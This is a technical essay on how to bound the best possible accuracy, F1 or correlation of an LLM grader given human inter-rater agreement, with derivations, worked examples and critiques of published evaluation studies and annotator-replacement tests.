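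Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six published statements that agreement between annotators is an upper limit on the performance of language-processing systems. None of the six cited a source, and neither the two researchers nor a professional literature-search service could find one. The search found six papers describing 20 systems that scored higher than the human agreement on their task. The tasks ranged from finding medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies in courtroom testimony. For these 20 systems, the median human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

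This evidence is weaker than the count suggests. The search was for systems that beat human agreement, so it can't show how common they are. Most of the comparisons are also between agreement and F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are positive) and recall (the share of positives that the system flags). Kappa and F1 are equal only when chance agreement is close to zero, which isn't true of a task like telling lies from truth. Agreement and system scores rise together across tasks, which Boguslav and Cohen cite as evidence that the results aren't just noise, but the two would rise together anyway because harder tasks lower both.

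In a simulation, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed that a model can agree with annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. Their paper, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, gave each item a number and had two simulated annotators say "yes" with a probability that rose smoothly with that number. A simple model was trained on 1,000 items, each labelled by one of the two annotators. On 100 new items, the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58, while the model's F1 against them averaged 0.67. Kappa was 0.16 between the annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator.

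A model grader can match a human rater more often than a second rater does because the grader's verdict is consistent, while the second rater's label contains random variation. If 90% of raters would call a transcript sycophantic, a grader that always labels it sycophantic will match a randomly chosen rater 90% of the time. A second randomly chosen rater has a 10% chance of labeling it not sycophantic, in which case she will probably disagree with the first. The two raters therefore agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%.

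Richie and colleagues then made the simulation less favourable to the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds, varied how random their labels were, hid from the model a factor that the annotators used, and in some runs added randomness to the model's answers. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 settings. In all eight exceptions it lacked the hidden factor, and in seven of them its answers also had added randomness. Different thresholds increased its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

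Current language models can track a group's average rating more closely than most individual raters do. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 grader's scores correlated with the average of the other participants' ratings more closely than those of 29 of 36 individual participants did. The grader tracked the group average about as well as the mean rating of two randomly chosen people did.

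*SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), which recommends add-on skills for AI agents, still calls the agreement between its two annotators a "human ceiling", although a grader's accuracy can exceed it. The mistake does no harm there, because the annotators had a kappa of 0.965 on relevance while the main grader differed from their consensus on 108 of 300 items. It matters when a grader has just reached the level of human agreement, because the team may stop improving it when its accuracy could still rise by several points.

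### The ceiling against one rater's label

Let *p* be the chance that a randomly chosen rater says "yes" to a given transcript. A grader that says "yes" will match the rater with probability *p*, and one that says "no" will match with probability 1 − *p*. The best it can do is to give the more probable answer every time, and it will then be wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Averaged over all transcripts, the ceiling is

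*C* = 1 − mean of min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

Two independent raters disagree when one says "yes" and the other "no", which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Their agreement is therefore

*A* = 1 − mean of 2*p*(1 − *p*).

A team can measure *A* directly but not *C*. To connect them, let *d* = |2*p* − 1|, the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. It is 0 when raters are evenly split and 1 when they all agree. On a single transcript, the best grader is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2 and two raters agree with probability (1 + *d*²)/2. Taking averages gives

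2*C* − 1 = mean of *d*, and 2*A* − 1 = mean of *d*².

Since *d* lies between 0 and 1, *d*² is never larger than *d*, so *A* ≤ *C*. And since a variance can't be negative, the square of the mean of *d* is at most the mean of *d*², so 2*C* − 1 ≤ √(2*A* − 1). Together these give

*A* ≤ *C* ≤ (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2.

With *A* = 0.82, the square root is 0.8 and the upper limit is 0.90. The ceiling is 90% if 10% of raters dissent on every transcript. It is 82% if raters are unanimous on 64% of transcripts and evenly split on the other 36%, because a grader can only guess on the split ones and will get half of them right. The range of possible ceilings is narrower when agreement is high. At 95% agreement it runs from 95.0% to 97.4%, and at 70% from 70.0% to 81.6%.

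The simulation by Richie and colleagues fits these limits. It had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels, so kappa equals 2*A* − 1 for the two annotators and 2*C* − 1 for a perfect grader. The annotators' kappa was 0.16, so a perfect grader's kappa could be at most √0.16, or 0.40. The model reached about 0.35.

The inequality comes from *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967), which studied a rule that labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar known item. With unlimited data, the two items are practically identical, so the rule errs as often as two independent labels of one item would differ. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives the result as 2E[*p*(1 − *p*)] ≤ 2*R*(1 − *R*), where E is the average over items and *R* is the lowest error rate any rule can achieve. If raters disagree on 18% of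 transcripts, *R* must be at least 10%, which gives the same 90% upper limit on accuracy.

The share of "no" labels can narrow the range. A grader that always outputs "no" matches every "no" label, so the ceiling can't be below the share of those labels. If raters agree on 82% of transcripts and only 12% of their labels are "yes", the ceiling must be between 88% and 90%. Sampling error widens the range. With 200 transcripts, the 82% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and applying the formula to both ends of that interval gives a range of roughly 77% to 93%.

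For a rubric with more than two categories, the lower limit is still *A*. The upper limit is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the smaller solution of (1 − *e*)² + *e*²/(*K* − 1) = *A* and *K* is the number of categories. For Tang and colleagues, two experts sorted phone agents' actions into three categories and agreed on 86.1% of the representative actions, which would put the ceiling between 86.1% and 92.6%.

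### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that raters are interchangeable. The reference labels and the labels used to measure agreement must therefore come from the same pool of people, working under the same conditions and randomly assigned to items. If the team measures agreement between two senior researchers but takes its reference labels from contractors, the formula gives the accuracy limit for the researchers' labels, which are not the ones used to score the grader.

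The formula also requires raters to label independently, so that once *p* is known, one rater's label carries no information about another's. Raters who confer or see the grader's verdict will agree more often than independent raters would, so the computed ceiling will be too high. A shared misreading of the rubric doesn't invalidate the formula, because *p* already reflects it. The ceiling limits how well a grader can match the labels, whether or not the labels are right.

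The accuracy ceiling is calculated for a grader that could in principle identify the more probable answer for every transcript. A grader given less information than the raters had may have a lower limit.

The pool of raters must also be large. Suppose only two people label transcripts and the team averages the grader's accuracy over both of them. Two labels drawn independently at random from this pool will come from the same person half the time, so the *A* in the formula should be the average of the raters' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other. If these are 90% and 82%, *A* is 86% and the range is 86% to 92.4%. Using the 82% alone would put the upper limit at 90% and could make a legitimate accuracy of 91% look impossible.

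*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that the average rater gives the true label at most √*M* of the time, where *M* is the mean agreement over all pairs of raters, including each rater paired with herself, which counts as 100% agreement. The proof works for any number of categories and assumes only that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. For two raters who agree on 82% of transcripts, *M* is 91% and the bound is 95.4%. A grader that always gave the true label would match the raters as often as they were right, so the same bound applies to its accuracy measured against their labels.

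### What more raters per transcript can add

Adding a third rater doesn't narrow the range if the team looks only at how often raters agree. The rate at which all three agree is always (3*A* − 1)/2, whatever the mixture of clear and disputed transcripts, so it adds nothing to what pairwise agreement already showed. For 82% agreement, this gives the 73% found earlier. Counting how many raters voted "yes" on each transcript can narrow the range when one answer is much more common than the other, but not when the votes are distributed symmetrically between "yes" and "no".

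Four ratings per transcript can distinguish the mixtures because four raters can split two against two. If every transcript draws 10% dissent, 4.9% of transcripts will split this way. If raters in general are evenly divided on 36% of transcripts and unanimous on the rest, 13.5% will. A sample of 200 transcripts is usually enough to show the difference, since the expected counts are about 10 and 27.

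Most real samples will fall between these extremes. If 9% of transcripts split two against two and *A* is 82%, the ceiling must lie between 85.5% and 88.6%, a range of three points rather than the eight points possible without the fourth rater. The ceiling is lowest when raters are evenly split on about 21% of transcripts and about 5% of raters dissent on each of the others. It is highest when raters are unanimous on 46% of transcripts and about 21% dissent on each of the others.

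If four raters are too expensive, a team can assume a shape for the distribution of *p* instead. A common choice is the beta distribution, which can put most transcripts near 0 or 1 and fewer in the middle. If the distribution is symmetric around one half, 82% agreement implies a maximum accuracy of 87%. This estimate depends on the assumed shape, so the team should report it together with the full range.

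### Majority-vote labels

When the reference label is a majority vote, the highest possible accuracy usually rises, because one rater's mistake no longer decides the label. Suppose each rater independently gives the less probable answer 10% of the time. The majority of three raters will give the more probable answer if all three or exactly two of them do, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. With five raters, the probability is 99.1%.

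If raters are equally likely to give a transcript either label, the majority vote of any odd number of them is also equally likely to be either label, so a grader can still match it only half the time. The effect of a majority vote therefore depends on how the disagreement is spread across transcripts. In each row below, pairs of raters agree on 82% of transcripts.

| How raters disagree | Two-two splits among four raters | Ceiling, one rater | Ceiling, majority of three | Ceiling, majority of five |
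|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% dissent on every transcript | 4.9% | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 46% unanimous, the rest with 21% dissent | 9.0% | 88.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| 21% evenly split, the rest with 5% dissent | 9.0% | 85.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| 36% evenly split, the rest unanimous | 13.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |

A grader that matches majority-of-three labels 88% of the time would be almost at the accuracy limit in the third row but more than nine points below the limit in the first. Paying for a second and third label on every transcript would not be worth the money if the sample looked like the last row.

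The calculation works only if the raters vote independently. When raters discuss a transcript and choose a label together, a confident speaker may sway the rest, and the voting formula no longer applies. Instead, a second panel can follow the same procedure on a sample of the same transcripts without seeing the original panel's labels, and the agreement between panels replaces *A*. If the panels agree on 92% of transcripts, the ceiling is between 92% and 95.8%. Boguslav and Cohen mention an option that takes less work, which is to measure how often an annotator agrees with the adjudicator who settles disputes. That figure will be too high for this purpose if the adjudicator has seen the annotator's labels.

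### Labels from a single rater

In many reference sets, one person labelled everything. The ceiling then depends on how consistently she labels, not on how often a second rater agrees with her, because the grader only has to predict her labels and can learn her stable habits. The calculation is the same as before, except that *p* is now the chance that this rater says "yes" and *A* is how often she gives the same label when she rates a transcript again. If she repeats her own label 90% of the time, the ceiling is between 90% and 94.7%, even if a colleague agrees with her on only 82% of transcripts.

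A grader can pick up such habits without anyone intending it, through labelled examples in the prompt, rubric edits made while reading that rater's labels, or training. Its accuracy can then be well above the agreement between raters. But some of that accuracy may reflect one person's reading of the rubric, and the grader could do worse against anyone else's labels.

Using the wrong agreement figure can make the accuracy limit look too low, as work on classifying EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) shows. Over several years, models' accuracy at telling normal from abnormal EEGs in a widely used set from Temple University Hospital rose only from 85.4% to 89.8%. Experts agree at about that level in routine practice, and some researchers had suggested a ceiling near 90%. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024) then reached 99.0% in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG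 Classification*. Earlier systems had cut each recording into short windows and usually averaged the results, which could hide a brief abnormality. The new system instead used a second model trained to combine the results.

Zhu and colleagues explain that routine agreement didn't apply because the curators had chosen recordings for their relevance to the task and a panel had labelled them by consensus. A model can learn the judgement of one rater or one team even when other experts would differ. In this example the judgement was a panel's, and the choice of recordings may also have helped.

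On a larger and less selective set, with labels extracted automatically from clinical reports, the same approach reached about 87%. Zhu and colleagues consider this close to the ceiling because published agreement between experts ranges from 82% to 88%. By the formula above, the ceiling could be as high as 90% to 94% at those levels of agreement, so the model may still have room to improve. Errors in the automatic labels could also be lowering its accuracy.

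### Estimating the ceiling directly from votes

If a team has several labels per transcript, it seems simplest to estimate *p* from the share of "yes" votes. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) propose this for yes/no tasks in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* They take the smaller of the two vote shares on each item and average these shares across items. The result estimates the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, and subtracting it from one gives the accuracy ceiling. The method needs neither a model nor the items themselves.

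The estimate works well when *p* is known accurately, but estimating *p* from a few votes makes disputed items look clearer than they are. Three raters can never split evenly. On a transcript where *p* is exactly one half, they will be unanimous a quarter of the time and vote two to one otherwise, so the minority share averages 0.25 when the true value is 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that the estimate is, on average, never above the true Bayes error, so the accuracy ceiling will look too high.

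The method is useless for finding the ceiling with two or three raters. When two raters disagree, the minority share is one half, and when three raters split, it is one third. With either number of raters, the estimated ceiling is (1 + *A*)/2, whatever the mixture of transcripts. For 82% agreement that is 91%, which is above the formula's maximum of 90%.

Adding raters brings the estimate closer to the true ceiling, but slowly. In the sample where 36% of transcripts are evenly split and the true ceiling is 82%, the method gives 86.4% on average with ten raters and 84.0% with fifty. Ushio and colleagues show that the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of raters on clear items, but only to the square root of that number on evenly split ones. In a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, most images are clear and each has around 50 labels. Their bound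 limits the bias there to less than 0.3 percentage points, whereas the earlier bound allowed 56.

A team with fewer raters can bracket the ceiling by adding an estimate that errs on the low side. The team holds out one rater's label and predicts it from the majority vote of the others. This prediction can't beat the ceiling on average, because it doesn't use the label it is tested on. With four raters, each held out in turn, a unanimous transcript counts as fully correct, a three-to-one split as three quarters correct, and a two-two split as wrong. If each rater has a 10% chance of dissenting on every transcript, the held-out test gives 87.8% and the vote-share method 90.2%, while the true ceiling is 90%. If raters in general are evenly divided on 36% of transcripts and agree on the rest, the two methods give 82.0% and 88.8%, and the true ceiling is 82%.

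The choice of estimator can decide whether a classifier seems to have reached its limit. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) examined GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. With seven emotion categories, the estimated lowest achievable error was 25.8% using vote shares and 39.1% using a method that corrects for small samples. The classifier's error was 38.8%, which is 13 points short of the accuracy ceiling by the first estimate and about at the ceiling by the second. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the classifier's error is irreducible, the one claim that held under every estimator and setting tried.

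These figures are for matching one randomly chosen annotator. Inoshita treats majority votes as having a separate ceiling, and warns against comparing a classifier's accuracy on one kind of label with the ceiling for another.

The raters must also work under the same conditions as those who produced the reference labels. For CIFAR-10, people found full-size photographs by searching for a category, and the images were shrunk afterwards. The 50 or so later raters saw only the shrunken images and disagreed more. When Ushio and colleagues put those votes into the original estimator, the estimated lowest possible error was higher than the error of an existing model, which is a warning sign. A team would get the same effect if it measured disagreement on shortened transcripts when the reference raters had read the full ones.

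If raters give a probability instead of a "yes" or "no", their answers can be perfectly calibrated and still imply the wrong ceiling. Suppose 30% of transcripts are positive and a rater answers "30%" to every one. Her probabilities are calibrated, since 30% of the transcripts she rates at 30% are positive, but they imply a ceiling of 70% even if every transcript is clear-cut. Ushio and colleagues show that a correction called isotonic calibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities while preserving their order, gives a sound estimate if there is enough data and the original probabilities rank the items correctly. The correction doesn't work for this rater because she gives every transcript the same probability.

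### Ceilings for correlations

For scores on a scale, the usual measure is a correlation and the ceiling takes a simpler form. Treat each human score as the transcript's true value plus independent noise. A noiseless grader returns the true value, and its correlation with the human scores is the standard deviation of the true values divided by that of the scores. The square of this ratio is the reliability, which the intraclass correlation measures. The ceiling is therefore

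highest correlation = √reliability.

If two raters' scores correlate at 0.64, a perfect grader can reach a correlation of 0.80, the square root of 0.64, with either of them. Bloom's 0.86 would be at the limit if the reliability of its human labels were 0.74. When the reference is the mean of *k* raters, its reliability is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one rater, and the limit is the square root of that value. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models of meaning with human ratings, uses this method. Its averages of eight ratings had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84, so the limits were 0.85 to 0.92.

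Averaging several ratings per item raises the ceiling considerably when individual ratings are noisy. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated images for how safe they felt, the ceiling on correlation rises from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The tested model's correlation of 0.26 was about 35% of the estimated ceiling for the available ratings, so most of the shortfall came from the model rather than from noise in the ratings.

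A reported "human ceiling" can be well below the highest accuracy the labels allow. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) had 80 people rate the fluency of 140 speech samples. A typical rater's scores correlated with the consensus at only 0.62, which the paper calls the human ceiling. But the average of 80 ratings has a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of 0.99. A scorer that beats 0.62 is better than a typical rater but may still be far from the limit.

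Transcripts often have different numbers of ratings, and raters may disagree much more on some than on others. The method in *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) accounts for both. For each item, it divides the variance of the ratings by the number of ratings to get the noise in that item's average. It then subtracts the mean of these noise terms from the variance of the averages across items, divides the result by that same variance, and takes the square root. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

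The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. Cumlin tested this on four datasets by splitting the raters into halves, computing the squared ceiling from one half, and comparing it with the actual correlation between the halves. For a set of speech clips with eight ratings each, the computed value was 0.798 and the actual correlation was 0.801. For another speech set with much noisier ratings, they were 0.258 and 0.297, so the method slightly understated the ceiling. Cumlin says a common shortcut compares a sample of ratings with averages that already include those ratings. The shortcut gave 0.716 for the noisier set, which would have made the labels look far more reliable than they were.

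A ceiling for each type of item is more useful than one for the whole set. On one speech-quality benchmark, Cumlin found that a model correlated with human ratings at 0.87 overall, against a ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. The lower reliability of the ratings on those clips explains only part of the drop.

Which reliability coefficient to use depends on who produced the scores. If one rater scored every transcript, a constant tendency to score high doesn't affect the correlation, so ICC(3,1) is appropriate. If different raters scored different transcripts, differences in how high they tend to score add noise, so ICC(2,1), which includes that noise, is appropriate. As with yes/no labels, a grader can also learn one rater's preferences. The limit then depends on how consistently that rater repeats their own scores, and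 agreement with other raters will understate the limit.

### Simulating a perfect grader for F1 and kappa

Accuracy is an average over transcripts, so the team can work out the best verdict for each one separately. F1 and kappa depend on totals across the whole sample, and no simple formula converts rater agreement into a ceiling for them. A simulation does the job for any metric:

1. Estimate *p* for each transcript, or choose a distribution of *p* that fits the raters' votes.
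2. Draw a set of reference labels at random from those probabilities, using the same number of raters and the same voting rule as the real labels.
3. Give a perfect grader the values of *p* but not the labels that were drawn, and let it choose the verdicts that maximize the metric.
4. Compute the metric, then repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, with newly drawn reference labels each time.

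In the third step, the best cutoff for *p* depends on whether the grader is scored on accuracy or F1. For accuracy, the grader should flag a transcript whenever *p* is above one half. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of the number of flags and the number of positive labels. Flagging one more transcript adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. If the best possible F1 is 0.6, a perfect grader should flag every transcript with *p* above 0.3.

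Suppose raters say "yes" 80% of the time on a tenth of the transcripts and 3% of the time on the rest. A perfect grader flags only that tenth. In a very large sample, this grader and a second rater would score as follows against one rater's labels.

| | Perfect grader | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Even a perfect grader can't get an F1 above 0.77 on these labels, although they look nearly flawless when measured by accuracy. A team that treated the second rater's score of 0.61 as the limit would stop improving its grader far too early.

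In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, Foley (2018) used simulation to test whether a set of 343 web pages, labelled for how controversial they were, could still show which systems were better. The metric was AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random controversial page above a random non-controversial one. The best published result was 0.856. Foley simulated human performance by drawing both the reference label and the prediction at random from each page's own annotators, which gave a median AUC of 0.852 over 10,000 runs. Other ways of simulating people gave medians from 0.64 to 0.89. Foley concluded that the dataset could no longer distinguish better systems from worse ones.

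That conclusion is too strong because the simulated predictions imitated human annotators, including their noise, so the resulting AUC measures rater agreement. A perfect grader would rank pages by *p* itself and score higher. A simulation of the highest achievable AUC must add noise only to the reference labels.

Estimating *p* as 67% from a two-to-one vote, and as certain from a unanimous vote, will make the simulated accuracy limit too high. It is safer to run the simulation with several distributions of *p* that fit the votes about equally well, including one with as many evenly split transcripts as the data allow, and to report the range of results.

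Simulation also shows how much a perfect grader's score varies by chance, if each run uses as many transcripts as the real evaluation. In the example above, a sample of 200 transcripts would contain about 21 positive labels. The perfect grader's F1 would average about 0.77 but vary between roughly 0.64 and 0.91 across sets of reference labels.

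## Testing whether the grader is below the limit

A grader can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other and still be well below the accuracy limit. This level of agreement therefore doesn't show that only ambiguous transcripts are left, though developers often conclude that it does. Suppose each rater has a 10% chance of dissenting on each transcript, so that pairs of raters agree on 82%. A grader that makes unrelated mistakes 10% of the time will also match a rater on 82% of transcripts, while a perfect grader would match a rater on 90%.

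### Three comparisons from 2026

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots flatter users, pose as human or encourage dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 grades 3,147 yes/no checks on replies to 969 opening messages. When people checked this grader, they agreed with each other on 88.9% of labels, and the grader agreed with them on 86.7%.

In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) challenge a model's stated position with philosophical arguments, such as that nobody can be certain of any claim. GPT-4o then grades whether the model gives way. On 30 responses, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the grader and people. Au and Noronha infer that most of the grader's errors come from ambiguous labels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* draws a similar conclusion from its kappas of 0.54 between experts and 0.52 between grader and expert.

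| | People with each other | Grader with people | Ceiling if raters are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 88.9% | 86.7% | 88.9% to 94.1% |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 69.0% (100 responses) | 70.9% (320 responses) | 69.0% to 82.4% |
| Au and Noronha | 70.0% (30 responses) | 77.6% (152 responses) | 70.0% to 81.6% |

Only the EUDAIMONIA grader, at 86.7%, scored below the bottom of the estimated range for its accuracy limit. People agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, which puts the bottom of the range at 88.9% and the top at (1 + √0.778)/2, or 94.1%. The grader is therefore 2 to 7 points below the limit, ignoring sampling error. This assumes that the 86.7% measures agreement with one rater's label. If it measures agreement with majority votes, the limit would usually be higher and the gap wider.

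A team can test whether the grader is below the limit by scoring each transcript that two raters have labelled. A transcript scores +1 if the raters agree and the grader contradicts them, −½ if the raters split, and 0 if all three labels match. For yes/no labels, the average score equals the agreement between the raters minus the grader's average agreement with the two of them. If the average's 95% interval lies above zero, the grader is below the limit, however the disagreement is spread over transcripts. With figures like EUDAIMONIA's, showing this would take about 830 labelled checks. If the average is zero or negative, the grader may still be below the limit, and the team needs four ratings per transcript to narrow the range.

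The EUDAIMONIA grader disagrees with people on 13.3% of labels, which is close to the lowest violation rate in the benchmark, 13.8% for Grok 4.7. That violation rate may still be about right, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Huang and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of models when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did the grading, so the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one grader, though it could still reflect mistakes that all three make.

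The other two comparisons are less informative about the limit. In both studies, one person's labels were the main reference, so the limit depends on how consistently that person labels, which neither study measured. If the experts in the user-disagreement study are interchangeable, the grader could be as much as 11 points below the limit. One reason to suspect a large gap is that the grader matched the experts on only 31 of the 69 responses where they agreed on the outcome of the claim. Merging the four possible outcomes into "kept" and "dropped" raised the match rate from 44.9% to 85.2%. The grader and the experts apparently differ on when a claim has been softened rather than kept, which a clearer definition might fix. However, the 100 responses that included these 69 may be unusual. With 31 matches on the 69, the grader could match the first expert on at most 62 of the 100, well below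 its 70.9% match rate on the full set.

For the philosophical attacks, 30 responses are too few to support a conclusion either way. An approximate 95% interval for the kappa of 0.395 runs from 0.06 to 0.73. Even if 0.395 were exact, a perfect grader could reach √0.395, or 0.63, when the two labels are about equally common. In the larger sample of 152, the grader reported that the model had given way in 22 cases where the human annotator disagreed, and the annotator reported it in 12 cases where the grader did not. This is only weak evidence that their thresholds differ, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight.

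### Correcting for mistakes in the labels

Some of the mismatches between a grader and a rater are the rater's mistakes, so measured accuracy can understate how often the grader is right. Suppose every transcript has a correct yes/no answer, the rater gets it wrong with probability *e*, and the grader gets it right with probability *a*. If their mistakes are independent, the two labels match when both are right or both are wrong:

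measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

Solving for *a* gives

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

With a measured accuracy of 82% and *e* = 0.10, the true accuracy is 0.72/0.80, or 90%.

The rater's error rate, *e*, can be estimated from how often raters agree. If raters also make mistakes independently of each other, and are equally likely to do so on every transcript, they agree with probability *A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*², so *e* = (1 − √(2*A* − 1))/2. For EUDAIMONIA this gives *e* = 5.9% and a true accuracy of 91.6%, so about one verdict in twelve would be wrong.

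The correction also magnifies sampling error. With *e* = 0.10, the margin of error grows from 5 points to 6.3, even if the team knows *e* exactly. A corrected accuracy well above 100% is a sign that one of the assumptions is false.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the grader and the raters make unrelated mistakes. They read the same transcript, so the same features can mislead both. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a third of the models' responses to a challenge contained an explicit apology, and 59% of the apologetic responses kept the original claim. A hurried rater and a weak grader might both take the apology as a sign that the model had backed down.

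Suppose a rater mislabels 10 of 100 transcripts and the grader matches her on 82. The grader's true accuracy depends on how many of her mistakes it shares:

| Transcripts both get wrong | Grader's mistakes | Grader's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 92% |
| 1 (as expected if mistakes are independent) | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 18 | 82% |
| 10 | 28 | 72% |

The formula gives 90% in every row, and agreement between raters can't show which row is right. If most raters are misled by the same apology, they will agree, and the estimate of *e* will be too low. The team needs some labels that don't share this error. It can build transcripts whose correct answers are known in advance, or have an expert read a sample slowly without seeing the raters' labels or the grader's verdicts.

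### When the grader is more accurate than its raters

If mistakes are independent and raters are equally accurate, a grader that matches a rater as often as another rater does is as accurate as a rater, and one that matches more often is more accurate. For example, if raters are right 90% of the time and the grader 95%, the grader will match a rater on 86% of transcripts, while two raters will match on 82%.

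Xu and colleagues, in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, give a way to show this superiority without knowing the correct answers. They compare two bounds:

- The average rater is right at most √*M* of the time, where *M* is the raters' mean agreement, self-pairs included.
- The model is right at least as often as it matches the pooled human label, such as a majority vote.

If the second figure is higher than the first by more than sampling error, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

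For the second bound, Xu and colleagues assume that when the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. Cases in which the model repeats the label's mistake therefore can't outnumber those in which the model is right and the label is wrong. Since all other matches are correct answers, the rate of matches can't exceed the model's true accuracy.

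With yes/no labels, this means the grader must be right on at least half of the transcripts that the pooled label gets wrong. If the rater's labels in the table above served as the reference, the bound would hold in the first three rows. It would fail in the last row, where the grader shares all ten of the rater's mistakes and has a measured accuracy of 82% but a true accuracy of 72%.

The method is also demanding. Suppose three raters are each independently right 90% of the time, so that pairs agree on 82% of transcripts. *M* is then 88%, and the average rater's accuracy can be at most 93.8%. A grader that is right 95% of the time makes half as many mistakes as a rater, but it matches the majority vote on only 92.5% of transcripts. That is below 93.8%, so the method can't certify it. A perfect grader matches the majority on 97.2%, which is high enough, but certifying it with 95% confidence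 would take about 3,750 transcripts under the paper's cautious allowance for sampling error.

### Tests of whether a grader can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed a test for a more modest claim, that researchers can justify using a model in place of another human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proceed as follows:

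1. At least three people label a shared sample, typically of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researchers set one rater aside. For each item, they compute the share of the remaining raters who match the grader, and the share who match the rater they set aside.
3. They count how often the grader does at least as well as that rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
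4. A paired *t*-test checks whether the grader's rate is higher than the rater's rate minus a margin. The margin allows for the cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts.
5. The researchers repeat this for every rater. They then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins at or below 5% even though the tests use overlapping data.
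6. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

A grader can pass this test and still be far below the accuracy limit. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. In one dataset, skilled annotators answered yes/no questions about how climate articles frame their subject. Gemini 1.5 Flash matched the majority label on 69% of items and GPT-4o on 80%, and both won against all four annotators. A team that stopped once Gemini had passed would have missed at least 11 points of accuracy on the same labels. Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best possible judge for categorical labels always gives the majority answer, and a grader can pass with much less agreement than that.

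A grader that fails the test may still be at the limit. When the remaining raters are inconsistent, it is hard to tell whether the grader or the excluded rater is closer to them, so even a perfect grader may fail if the sample is too small.

The test requires the same people to label many of the same items. In large labelling projects, each person may see only a few items, and many datasets don't record who labelled what. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for such data, which needs at least three human labels per item but no rater identities. It draws items at random with replacement and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a second panel by replacing one of the three with the grader's label, and computes Krippendorff's alpha for both panels. It repeats this many times, and the grader passes if the replacement lowers alpha by no more than a set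 margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

By default, the margin is 10% of the disagreement between people. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.56. In simulations with 200 items, this rule accepted 98% of graders that were more accurate than the raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate ones.

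Across 20 real datasets, models passed in 35.3% of model-dataset pairs when they reasoned step by step, and in 47.3% with the best prompt for each pair. One dataset of small photographs also had independent correct labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Eight of the nine model-prompt pairs that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate pairs did.

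Because the margin grows with human disagreement, a useless grader can pass the test when people hardly agree. In simulations, graders that answered at random began to pass once alpha between people fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that any bias shared by people and the grader limits every test that relies on human labels.

How far these standards lie below the ceiling is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose half of the transcripts are positive, three raters are each right 90% of the time, and all mistakes are independent. With a large enough sample, a grader would need the following to pass:

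| Standard | Grader's true accuracy | Match with one rater's label |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test, margin for experts | above 65% | above 62% |
| Alternative Annotator Test, margin for crowd workers | above 77.5% | above 72% |
| AltRA-Test, default margin | above 86.6% | above 79.3% |
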